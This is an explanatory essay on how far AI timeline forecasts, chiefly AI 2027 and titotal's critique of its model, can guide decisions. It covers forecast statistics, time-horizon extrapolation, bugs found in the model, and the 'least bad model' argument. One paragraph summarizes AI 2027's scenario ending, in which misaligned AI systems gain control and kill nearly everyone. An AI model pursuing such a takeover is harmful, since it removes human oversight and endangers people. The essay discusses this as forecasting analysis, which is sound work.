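# How far AI timeline forecasts can guide action

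## The remark about "peak" forecasting and the terms of the dispute

An AI timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which artificial intelligence reaches a stated level of ability, such as doing all the coding work of a company's engineers. Forecasters build these distributions from trends in test results, estimates of computing power and research effort, and a good deal of personal judgment. The dates matter to anyone deciding how soon to prepare, but a single forecaster's range of plausible dates can span decades. People therefore disagree about a more basic question, which is whether the best current forecasts are good enough to act on.

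AI 2027 was the most widely discussed timeline forecast of 2025. In an exchange that June, an AI 2027 author joked in a comment thread that the work was "what peak AI forecasting performance looks like". The comment was addressed to titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) replied that if this truly was the peak, perhaps people should not take forecasting very seriously. Titotal added that physicists generally want a model to have either a strong conceptual justification or a demonstrated fit with existing data before they use it to make decisions, and in titotal's view this one had neither.

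That reply combines three questions. One is whether AI 2027 was the best forecast available. On the day titotal's critique appeared, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote its timelines model, commented under the critique that the model was "(unfortunately) the world's state-of-the-art" and challenged others to do better. He also called it the "least bad" model, a phrase that has remained in the debate. titotal offered no rival model and said that any they attempted would probably be very shaky too. Lifland guessed that titotal might prefer a simpler extrapolation of the same test data, but nobody in the thread proposed a model that both sides accepted as better.

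The best available forecast may still not be good enough to be useful. The best forecast of the weather on a given day next year is hardly more useful than the seasonal average, and knowing that no one can improve on it doesn't help a farmer. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, defended the forecast in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* but granted that a model has to meet some minimum standard to be useful, however poor its competitors. He thought AI 2027 met that standard.

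titotal advised readers to look for plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and to avoid actions that would "blow up in your face" if they turned out to be badly wrong. A reader could accept every fault titotal found in the model and still reject this advice, or think the model rather good and still follow it.

### What AI 2027 was

AI 2027 is a month-by-month story about how AI might surpass human ability. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the group after breaking with OpenAI in mid-2024, and some of his standing came from an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes that piece as reading, years later, like a garbled but basically reasonable history. The blog belongs to Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen worked on the new scenario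 full time. Romeo Dean contributed the forecasts of computing power and security, and Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

In the story, AI systems speed up AI research through 2026 and come close to automating all coding in early 2027. They then help build better successors, which build still better ones, and by December 2027 they far surpass the best humans at every cognitive task. The story has two endings. In one, the United States and China keep racing, and AI systems with aims of their own gain control and kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the leading company slows down for a few months, changes its methods and manages to keep its systems working for people.

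Nobody on the team expected events to follow this scenario exactly. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the aim was to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and he acknowledged that every concrete detail makes the whole scenario less likely. For instance, the team had to give the AI systems a particular set of goals, and he recalled putting the probability of the set they chose at perhaps 10% or 20%.

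A set of quantitative supplements supported the story, and titotal criticized one of them, the model of when AI would automate coding. Lifland told AXRP that the team settled the story's dates early, finished this timelines model late, and then changed little because moving the events by a year or two would have taken a great deal of rewriting. He described the timelines supplement as mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning.

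The forecast had a large readership for work of this kind. A few weeks after it was published, AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* reported almost a million visitors to the website and 166,000 views of one long interview, and listed talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. Lifland put the response at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. titotal had at first meant to ignore the forecast and wait for it to fail, but changed course after a video about it drew millions of views. titotal objected most to people "basing life decisions" on the model.

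The title also caused trouble. When the writing began, Kokotajlo's median for the arrival of AI that could automate all human work was 2027, but by publication he had moved it to 2028. Lifland's median for the earlier step of automating coding was 2030. The defence of the title is that nearly everyone on the team regarded 2027 as the single most likely year, or close to it. Someone can coherently believe that and still expect 2027 to pass without the event, but the position needs explaining.

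### How to read a timeline forecast

Suppose that a forecaster, writing at the end of 2025, assigns these chances to the arrival of some AI milestone. The numbers are invented.

| Arrival | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| 2030 | 8% | 63% |
| 2031–2035 | 17% | 80% |
| 2036–2040 | 10% | 90% |
| Later, or never | 10% | 100% |

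The mode is the single most likely date, here 2027. The median is the date with half the probability on each side. The running total passes 50% during 2029, so the median falls in that year. This forecaster thinks 2027 likelier than any other year and also gives a 70% chance that it will end without the milestone. (An average date would be no help, because it has no value once the forecaster allows any chance of "never".)

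The peak and the median differ because the distribution is skewed. AI can arrive much later than next year but not much sooner. The AI Futures Project explained the gap in its own forecast with an example about shocks. If a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening, a writer who picks the most likely course at every turn leaves all three out of the story. Yet if they are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, and any of them could delay AI. Other people's forecasts are skewed in the same way. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cited public prediction platforms where the forecasts for general AI peaked in or at the very end of 2027 and had medians in 2031.

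Confusing the mode with the median leads to misleading news reports. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists newspaper articles, including the Guardian's, that compared the old modal year with newer median dates and reported the difference as a delay. The authors had moved their medians later, but part of the reported delay came from switching from the mode to the median.

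An 80% interval is a range that the forecaster thinks has an 80% chance of containing the outcome. It usually leaves out a tenth of the probability at each end, which in the table gives 2027 to 2040. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the supplement that titotal examined, gave wider intervals in its overall forecasts for the automation of coding. Lifland's median was 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to some time after 2050. Jurkovic's median was 2028, with an interval from 2026 to 2040. Professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch, whom the team had asked for an outside view, gave a median of 2033, with an interval from 2027 to some time after 2050.

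Forecasters call the narrowness of a forecast its sharpness. A rival who gave 2027 to 2029 as an 80% interval for the invented milestone would have a much sharper forecast than the one in the table, and a planner would much prefer it, provided the rival's probabilities could be trusted. Probabilities can be trusted when they are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often the events happen. About eight in ten of a well-calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals contain the answer. A calibrated forecast can still be too vague to be of much use. Someone who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning may be perfectly calibrated but never help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. A sharp forecast that is poorly calibrated is worse, since it encourages people to risk a lot on a particular date.

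A milestone arrives only once, which makes calibration hard to check. If the invented milestone came in 2033, the table's interval would contain it and the rival's would not, but one hit and one miss are little evidence of how well calibrated either forecaster is. No single arrival date could settle titotal's claim that even the very wide distributions in AI 2027 were "severe underestimates" of the uncertainty, because that is a claim about calibration.

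### Time horizons and milestones

Most of the numbers in the dispute are based on one measure, the time horizon. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, collects tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long each takes a skilled human. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the system's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses a chosen rate, usually 50% or 80%. It doesn't measure how long the AI itself works. In the data that Lifland and Jurkovic used, the leading model of March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, so it succeeded on about 80% of tasks that take a person that long. For their forecast, they added the condition that the AI must finish at least as quickly and cheaply as a human would.

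Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP and worked at METR when he recorded the interview, pointed out that the measure's human times come only from people who succeeded. A task that only one person in ten thousand could do would count as a one-hour task if that person took an hour.

To convert a time horizon into a date, a forecaster must decide how long a horizon the milestone requires and how fast horizons grow. Growth is usually measured by doubling time. Going from 15 minutes to a working month of about 167 hours takes a little over nine doublings. That is about five and a half years with a doubling time of seven months, METR's figure for 2019 to 2025, or three and a half years with four and a half months, the central estimate in the AI 2027 model. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, growth is superexponential and the date comes sooner. One of the main disagreements between titotal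 and the authors was how much weight to give that possibility.

The forecasts also concern several milestones. In the 2025 model, the milestone was the superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic defined this as an AI system that can do the coding work of AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies at that speed for every human research engineer, using 5% of its computing budget. The definition doesn't include deciding which experiments to run. Later work by the same group uses a less demanding milestone, the automated coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

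Coding comes first in these models because the group expects automated coding to lead to the automation of all AI research, after which progress could become very fast. The next step is the superhuman AI researcher, an AI that is better than the best human researchers at all of AI research, not just coding. The steps after that are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the group defines as AI that outperforms top human experts at practically every cognitive task, and superintelligence, which outperforms them by a wide margin.

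Two forecasts with different dates may therefore not disagree, if one is for the automated coder and the other for AGI. Readers also cannot subtract one median from the other to get the time between the milestones. Lifland told AXRP that his medians for the automated coder and AGI were three years apart, but his median for the gap was about a year and a quarter. Both distributions have long tails, so the difference between their medians need not equal the median time between the milestones.

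### Four answers

titotal holds that a model with neither strong theory behind it nor a good fit to the data should not guide decisions, whether or not anyone has a better one. Mowshowitz's answer, in thezvi's reply, is that people have to make the decisions anyway, and that a stated probability with reasons attached serves them better than a guess without either. A narrower objection concerns governments: public policy, on this view, needs firmer evidence than the probabilities that experts assign. The remaining answer is to prefer robust plans, those whose results are acceptable across a wide range of arrival dates, so that less depends on the forecast in the first place.

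The two sides partly agree. titotal's closing advice was to look for robust plans. Lifland reread this advice two days later and wrote in the comments under the critique that he basically agreed with it on one plausible interpretation, though he doubted anyone could follow it without at least a vague idea of how likely the various dates are.

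## The case that the best model is too weak to act on

titotal made this case by taking apart about 300 lines of code. Lifland and Jurkovic had published the code in April 2025 to estimate when the superhuman coder would arrive, and it does so in two ways. The time-horizon method extends METR's trend until AI can handle tasks as long as a superhuman coder would have to manage. The benchmarks-and-gaps method, which Lifland preferred, starts from a test of AI research skills and adds time for everything the test leaves out. Both methods then shorten the wait, because AI systems will help with the research. Each run of the program draws most of its inputs at random from ranges that the forecasters chose and turns them into an arrival date. The forecast is the spread of dates over many runs.

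On the day the critique appeared, Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledged several mistakes in a comment and promised titotal $500 from a bounty programme for finding errors. Months later they answered the objections one by one in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

### Extending the time horizon

AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* says that "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start". The line is the trend in METR's chart of time horizons, which is roughly straight on a logarithmic scale. Lifland and Jurkovic started from the 80% horizon of 15 minutes. They then had to decide how long a horizon the superhuman coder needs, how long a doubling takes, and whether later doublings take less time.

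Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed widely on the required horizon. Lifland's median was ten years of working time, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. He set it high to allow for the difference between METR's tasks and real work. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half. Both used a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is between METR's long-run figure of seven months and its figure of three and a half months for 2024 onward. Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to growth that slows down, while Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%. In the superexponential runs, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. They added about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models in-house than they have released.

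The forecast depends heavily on the choice of growth curve. A working year is 2,000 hours, so ten working years is 80,000 times as long as 15 minutes, or a little over 16 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, that takes about six years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it takes about three. Meeting Jurkovic's lower requirement takes only ten doublings, or 45 months at the steady pace and 29 months with the 10% reduction.

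### Why the horizon becomes infinite

Suppose the first doubling takes a time T0 and each later one is shorter by a fraction a. The second doubling takes T0(1 − a), the third takes T0(1 − a)², and so on. These terms shrink fast enough for an endless series of them to have a finite sum:

T0 + T0(1 − a) + T0(1 − a)² + … = T0/a

Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into the time T0/a, after which the horizon is infinite. With the AI 2027 values of 4.5 months and 10%, that time is 45 months, which runs out around the start of 2029. titotal rearranged the sum to give the horizon H after a time t, starting from H0:

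H = H0 × (1 − at/T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

With the same values, a horizon of 15 minutes grows to about two hours after one year and to five working years after three. After three and a half years it is nearly 7,000 working years, and three months later it is infinite. Beyond that point the formula returns complex numbers, but this causes no problem in the program because it stops each run when the horizon reaches the required length.

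The starting horizon does not appear in T0/a. titotal credits a Reddit user with demonstrating this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The program still gave mid-2026 as the most likely arrival date and 2035 as the median. titotal concluded that anyone using such an odd curve should have strong evidence for it.

The AI Futures Project answered that a person who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, since the ease of doubling depends on how capable AI already is. Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes. Under this rule the first doubling would take some 16 years, and the horizon would not become infinite for more than 160. That disposes of the nanosecond example, but T0 and a still fix the date between them, and Lifland had little basis for a. He told AXRP that he had set the factor of 0.9 between doublings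 because it "seems roughly reasonable". His later medians were 0.92 for that factor and 5.5 to 6 months for the doubling time. In the formula above, those numbers give about six years instead of 45 months. (His later model measures progress in computing power and research gains rather than in months, so this only shows how sensitive the result is to the inputs.)

titotal also objected that neither a nor the starting horizon had any uncertainty attached. Every superexponential run used exactly 10%, and every run started from exactly 15 minutes. Lifland gave a a range in a revision of May 2025, and this moved the median by one month. The AI Futures Project thought a range for the starting horizon would make little difference either, and that seems right, because an error of a factor of two there is only one doubling. The rate matters more in the individual runs. At 5% the doublings run out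 after 90 months and at 15% after 30, so a single fixed rate made the forecast narrower than the authors' knowledge justified.

### Reasons to expect faster doublings

titotal found it harder to accept that the authors gave superexponential growth 40% or 45% in the first place. One of their reasons was that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this points the other way. If older models waited seven months for release and newer ones waited one, the models were really further apart in time than their release dates suggest, and progress was slower. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed and withdrew the argument. Another reason was METR's finding that horizons had grown faster since 2024. Both sides now treat that as weak evidence, since a one-off gain from training AI to work through long tasks could explain it.

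Two conceptual arguments are left. Long tasks depend heavily on planning and on noticing one's own mistakes, and these skills transfer between tasks. An AI that can do a year's work may therefore need to learn little more to do two years' work, whereas going from one minute to two takes a good deal of specialized knowledge. titotal doubted this, especially for language models, which can learn from many tutorials for short jobs but very few for long ones. Lifland later tested his own intuition by estimating how hard various jumps would be without looking at what his answers implied. Comparing the jump from one hour to four hours with the jump from one week to four weeks, his estimates implied that each doubling was about 0.93 times as hard as the one before. When he compared weeks with years, the factor was about 0.7. His estimates therefore did not fit a constant factor, but he kept one because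 he found no equally simple function that fitted better.

The other argument starts from the definition of a time horizon. An AI that beats human coders at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, so if such an AI arrives at a finite date, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. METR made the same argument in its paper. titotal replied that an infinite horizon would mean succeeding at a task that takes a human infinitely long. The AI Futures Project answered that the AI only has to succeed at whatever humans can do, however long it takes them.

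The project is right about the definition, but the definition doesn't determine when the curve starts to bend. The horizon could double at a steady pace until shortly before such an AI arrives. The project called this conceivable but thought a gradual bend more likely. Lifland told AXRP that he now gives about 90% to superexponential growth. He also said the method has two big limitations. The shape of that growth is hard to set, and people "disagree wildly" about the level of ability that automated coding requires. When Filan asked whether someone with different intuitions could just as legitimately put the infinite horizon in 2045, Lifland said that relying on intuition in this way was unavoidable for now.

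### Two fits and six curves

When METR's chart had 11 data points, titotal fitted the superexponential curve to them, leaving out the effect of AI-assisted research, and got a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, T0 = 0.3855 years and a = 8.38%. With these values, the horizon becomes infinite after 0.3855/0.0838, or about 4.6 years, which is before 2030.

titotal fitted a second curve to the same points and called it "quadexp". It also has three adjustable numbers, and the number of doublings after t years is 2.17t + 0.1t². Its doublings get shorter too, but the horizon stays finite at every date. The two curves fit the data about equally well. For 2030, one gives an infinite horizon and the other gives a few months.

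Lifland replied that, if growth is superexponential at all, he found titotal's curve less plausible than his own. Among other things, he wants a curve to reach infinity at a finite level of progress, and quadexp never does. His preference must therefore come from the conceptual arguments, not from the 11 points. Lifland and Kokotajlo accept this, writing that the past data are little evidence for or against superexponential growth.

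titotal then drew six curves, each with a story that could make it sound reasonable, and read off when each would reach the horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland required.

| Curve and its assumption | Jurkovic's requirement | Lifland's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve with AI-assisted research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
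| The fast growth of 2024–2025 continues at a steady rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at a horizon of ten hours | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of these and did not think them equally likely. Some fit only if the forecaster has an excuse for ignoring the earlier points, and the ten-hour ceiling in the last one is arbitrary. titotal summed up the range as running from "in less than a year" to "never". The AI Futures Project did not dispute any of it and said the section would have been at home on its own blog. Its defence is that forecasters have to weigh such curves with arguments from outside the data.

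### The speed-up from AI-assisted research

Both methods first work out how many months of progress remain at the pace of 2024. The program then gets through those months faster and faster as AI takes over more of the research. It uses a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI companies improve their algorithms with AI help than without it. The forecasters started the multiplier at about 1.1. By the arrival of the superhuman coder, Lifland's median for it was 8.5 and Jurkovic's was 5.5. In between, the code raised it by equal proportions. If P months of progress are needed and p of them are complete, Lifland's multiplier is

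V = 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^(p/P)

which is 3.06 at the halfway point. The authors assumed that better algorithms supplied half of AI progress in 2024 and that growth in computing power, which AI help leaves unchanged, supplied the rest. The overall pace is therefore (V + 1)/2. Lifland's median requirement was roughly 60 months of progress, and at this pace they take about 31 months. This means that even the "exponential" runs were superexponential in calendar time. titotal complained that the write-up obscured this, and the authors have since clarified it.

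titotal tested the formula by running it backwards from 2025, an exercise known as backcasting. The result was that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate, in the same document, was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. The multiplier also fell below 1 for earlier years, as if AI tools had slowed the research down.

Lifland and Kokotajlo traced the contradiction to a bug. They had meant to apply the formula only to the part of the multiplier above 1, so that this part would grow from 0.1 to 7.5 in equal proportional steps. The multiplier at the halfway point would then have been 1.87 instead of 3.06. In the simplified calculation above, the correction lengthens the wait from about 31 months to about 39. In their full simulations, it moved the median by nine months.

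The corrected superexponential runs also match METR's past data much better. The forecasters attribute the match to luck, because they had not run this check before publishing. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, had accepted titotal's point about the multiplier but didn't think it was worth designing the superexponential curves to match the past, since they describe something that hasn't happened yet. But much of the mismatch came from the same bug, so a backcast can catch a coding mistake even when nobody expects the future to resemble the past.

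A different mistake had a larger effect. In the program, an AI that doubled the speed of research also doubled the speed at which algorithms improved. As Lifland explained to AXRP, this is wrong because researchers make the easy improvements first, so the same effort achieves less later on. In the extreme case, an AI that speeds up research a million times makes almost no progress if algorithms are already close to their limit. Peter Johnson, another critic, prompted the correction and also received $500. It added 13 months to the median of the time-horizon method.

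### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland's preferred method begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR built. The forecasters used five of its seven tasks and called the benchmark "saturated" at an average score of 1.5, which they thought was about what the best human could achieve in eight hours per task. The best AI score at the time was roughly 0.6. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores and got a saturation date in 2026.

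An AI with that score would still fall short of a superhuman coder, so they listed the remaining gaps and estimated how long each would take to close. The table gives their medians, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take humans about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large and complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
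| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The intervals around these numbers are wide. Lifland's for work without ready-made feedback runs from less than a month to almost four years.

titotal found that the fitted curve never enters the simulation. The code takes the saturation date from a range that each forecaster typed in. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026, while the curve gave roughly early 2026 to early 2027. titotal at first accused the authors of leaving these ranges out of the write-up, then retracted the charge because a table did list them, but still thought most readers would assume that the curve fed the model. Lifland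 and Kokotajlo agreed that the text was unclear. They defended the practice of adjusting a fit by judgment, and Lifland had thought the fitted curve too certain. But they basically agreed that the RE-Bench step served no purpose, and they dropped it from their next model.

They defended their assumption that the S-curve of scores would level off near 2.0. When titotal instead fitted the ceiling to the data, it came out close to the current scores, which implied that AI would never reach 1.5. Lifland answered that a ceiling of 0.5 makes no sense when METR's own reference solutions score 1.0. He was right to reject that fit, but the ceiling then had to come from judgment, because no one could tell from the scores where an S-curve would level off before it had clearly begun to flatten.

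The estimates of the gaps are even harder to check, because they are guesses about systems that do not exist yet. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch endorsed the method as "clever", but its forecasters' own inputs gave a median of 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. *Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that people have a poor record of listing such gaps, because they tend to discover new ones after AI crosses the old ones. It also includes a reply that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from what superhuman coding requires, with the concession that the record is a warning. The allowance for "anything else" is meant to cover unlisted gaps, and FutureSearch made it almost three times as large as Lifland did. Mowshowitz, who defended the forecast as a whole, agreed that this part was mostly guessing.

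### What the corrections changed

Lifland's May 2025 revision moved the time-horizon method's median from August 2027 to February 2029, and the benchmarks-and-gaps method's median from December 2028 to March 2030. Besides the correction for diminishing returns, he let superexponential growth begin at longer horizons in many runs instead of at the start, because he thought the argument from planning skills was stronger for tasks that take months or years than for tasks that take hours. titotal, who had written most of the critique before seeing the revision, liked the added uncertainty about the rate of speed-up but found the delayed start "bizarre". titotal also objected that the revision added many new equations with little explanation and, again, no comparison with past data.

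With the interpolation bug fixed as well, the time-horizon median moved to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo called the change substantial but normal for a young field. They pointed to an earlier model by Tom Davidson, in which correcting some badly mistaken estimates would have moved the median from around 2040 to around 2030.

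The new median is well inside the 80% interval, 2025 to 2039, that Lifland had given for this method in April. The correction would have changed little for someone who had planned around the whole interval, but a plan built around August 2027 would have been off by more than two years before any new evidence about AI came in. If corrections of this size are normal, a reader should widen any new model's interval somewhat, because the simulation does not allow for mistakes in its own code. The AI Futures Project agreed "to some extent" that the original intervals were too narrow.

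titotal had one more complaint, about a chart that Scott Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared when new AI models came out. They presented it as AI 2027's forecast, but it did not come from the timelines model. Its caption gave a 15% reduction per doubling where the model used 10%. Lifland and Kokotajlo apologized and later found a separate bug in the chart's own code. They added that the model's typical path to a March 2027 arrival rose more slowly in 2025 than the chart did, so the new results would have looked like stronger support for early dates if they had used it. That is probably true, but it doesn't help readers who had judged the model by how well the chart fitted the data.

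### From a weak model to a decision

Many of these faults are specific to this model. The interpolation bug, the unused benchmark fit, the missing ranges and the misleading chart don't count against a different forecast that uses METR's data, but they do suggest that nobody checked this one carefully enough. Hundreds of people reviewed AI 2027 before it came out, according to its authors, yet the bug remained until an outsider ran the formula backwards.

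The two fitted curves are a problem for every extrapolation from METR's data, including METR's own straight line. Like METR, titotal preferred a plain exponential when there are only 11 data points. This is a sensible way to describe the data, but as a forecast it assumes that the growth rate will stay constant. Mowshowitz complained that talk of a return to the long-term trend comes close to assuming the conclusion, because the two sides disagree about whether the trend will bend. The plain exponential also doesn't specify how long a horizon the superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's and Lifland's estimates of that horizon give dates four years apart on the same line, as the table of six curves shows.

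The reasonable response to the six curves is to widen the distribution of arrival dates, mostly on the late side. The critique is not evidence that AI will arrive late, because data that cannot distinguish arrival in 2026 from no arrival at all cannot support confidence in a distant date either. titotal did not claim that they could, and gave no probabilities for early or late arrival.

The remaining part of the case is titotal's rule that a model needs strong theory or a good fit to the data before people act on it. Mowshowitz thought this was a standard from physics that no forecast of human affairs can meet. *The practical value of flawed models* praises the technical work but finds titotal far more confident about the philosophical conclusions than about the timelines. The AI Futures Project compared its work with military wargames about Taiwan, which help commanders prepare although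 nobody expects them to predict a war precisely. The comparison suits the AI 2027 story better than the timelines model, because a wargame explores what might happen in an invasion and doesn't have to predict the year.

The checks that titotal ran had little to do with physics and would suit any field that uses computer models. They tested whether the code does what the write-up says, whether the results agree with the authors' own estimates, and whether a small change in an arbitrary number moves the answer by years. A model can pass them without being as accurate as a calculation for a moon landing, which would be too strict a standard. A commenter under the critique recalled an example from economics, *Growth in a Time of Debt*, which politicians in Europe used to justify austerity until other researchers found a spreadsheet error that had left some countries out of an average. The AI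 2027 model failed several of these checks in April 2025 and did better on them after the corrections.

How much the remaining weakness matters depends on what someone uses the forecast for. Another commenter, Arepo, who had read the critique in draft, thought AI 2027 was reasonable as a claim that nobody should dismiss such an early date out of hand, but much less defensible as a reason to move a large share of the world's charitable resources into preparing for AGI in 2027. A third commenter, Gregory Lewis, suggested combining many different models, including some in which progress stalls, and giving this one very little weight. That would make an error in any single model matter less, but somebody would still have to choose the weights, and the 11 data points are little help in choosing them.

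## The case for acting on the best forecast available

Mowshowitz accepted a good part of titotal's criticism but still thought people should use the forecast because, as he wrote on thezvi, "you don't get to punt the decisions". A student choosing a degree or a foundation choosing what to fund can't wait for a forecast that meets a physicist's standards. Both already have some expectation of how soon AI will change things, even if they have never put a number on it, and they will act on that expectation if they refuse to use a stated probability.

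Mowshowitz also appeals to Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. Under this rule, even weak evidence counts, though it moves the probability less. He applied this to his own forecast, which moved modestly earlier in response to AI 2027, but his median stayed substantially later than 2027.

*The practical value of flawed models* extends the argument to people who do nothing, since they are also following a model, such as the rule that staying in your current job is usually the right move. That rule is sensible if the next ten years resemble the last ten, so a person who follows it is betting that they will. The essay regards saving less for a few years, or putting off having children, as a fair hedge against the early arrival of powerful AI, and says that neither does irreversible damage if AI comes late. But putting off having children can do irreversible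 damage, since some people who wait find that they can no longer have them.

People often act on rough probabilities in fields other than AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those of the engineers who opposed launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Those engineers also lacked large statistical trials, and the paper argues that people have to rely on such rough evidence when they must make a choice and doing nothing is one of the options. It calls the difference between the two cases one of degree, but the degree matters because the engineers had examined damaged seals from earlier flights, while AI forecasters have had no superhuman coder to examine.

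Mowshowitz therefore compares the forecast with guesswork. He writes that most public statements about the future of AI would fail titotal's tests almost at once, because there is nothing behind them to test. Lifland's "least bad" defence has a similar basis. Ben West, another commenter under titotal's critique, pressed that defence by asking which model titotal thought was better. West wrote that if no model has strong theory or a good fit to the data behind it, he didn't understand how titotal recommended that people make decisions.

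### From "best available" to "good enough to use"

The argument can be set out in five steps.

1. People have to make some decisions now whose results depend on when AI reaches a certain level of ability.
2. Anyone who makes such a decision relies on some expectation about the date, stated or not.
3. A more accurate expectation is a better guide than a less accurate one.
4. The AI 2027 forecast is the best available.
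5. People should therefore rely on the AI 2027 forecast.

The first three steps are hard to dispute, although the first covers fewer decisions than it may seem to, because waiting a year for more evidence sometimes does little harm. The fourth is the problem, because Lifland was comparing his model with other timelines models. The conclusion follows only if the forecast is also more accurate than whatever a person would use without it, which could be something very simple.

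One simple alternative to a detailed model is a broad prior, a spread of probability over many years that someone might hold before looking at any model. Another is METR's straight trend line, which titotal preferred, although West thought titotal expected AI later than the line implies. The AI 2027 model is roughly that line with added assumptions about faster doublings and AI-assisted research, which could make it more or less accurate. Meteorologists settle this kind of question by comparing their forecasts with the seasonal average over thousands of days, but no such record exists for a milestone that arrives only once.

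Lifland defends the extra assumptions because he thinks a forecaster should make a best guess for every factor that matters. titotal objects that a complicated model is often worse than a simple one when the data are sparse and noisy. Lifland has a point, because leaving out AI-assisted research amounts to assuming it has no effect, which hardly anyone believes. But a forecaster who sets a dozen uncertain inputs by judgment can unintentionally steer the result towards what they already believe. Lifland acknowledged in the discussion that he had probably done this to some extent, and that the number of adjustable inputs was a reason to distrust the forecast. Neither argument shows which model is more accurate.

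### Grading on a curve

Thane, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, objected to defending a forecast as the least bad available, because the best mark in a class where everyone failed is still a fail. Thane gave some weight to the opinions of the AI 2027 authors, who had predicted AI well in the past, but thought that graphs adjusted to fit those opinions added little to them.

Mowshowitz also accepted a minimum standard, and he came closest to defining it when he asked whether people decide better with such a model than with "I made it up". This test is reasonable, but the fourth step left out that comparison, and he gave no evidence that the forecast passes.

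JWS, a commenter on the EA Forum, went further than Thane and argued that a poor model can be worse than no model. By "model" JWS meant a formal, quantified exercise like AI 2027. JWS gave two examples from economics.

### Samuelson and the Soviet economy

The 1961 edition of Paul Samuelson's economics textbook, the best known of the postwar decades, included a graph that projected Soviet and American output under a range of growth rates for each country. Levy and Peart (2006), in *The fragility of a discipline when a model has monopoly status*, read two dates off the graph in each of three editions. The earlier date is when Soviet output would overtake American output if the Soviet economy grew as fast as Samuelson thought possible and the American economy grew slowly. The later date assumes both grew fast. Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010) gives the dates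 for the 1980 edition.

| Edition | Earlier date | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 1984 | 1997 |
| 1967 | 1977 | 1995 |
| 1970 | 1988 | 2005 |
| 1980 | 2002 | 2012 |

JWS overstated Samuelson's forecast by describing it as a prediction that the Soviet Union would "inevitably" overtake the United States. Both columns assume the fastest Soviet growth, but the graph also had a slower Soviet path. Marginal Revolution's summary that the dates kept moving further into the future is not quite right either, since both dates moved closer in 1967. But the forecast did fail, and Samuelson's handling of the failure was worse than the numerical error. The 1967 edition suggested that bad weather, poor crops and a shorter working week might have kept Soviet growth at the bottom of its projected range. The 1970 edition repeated the explanation, restarted the graph from 1970 and kept the prediction.

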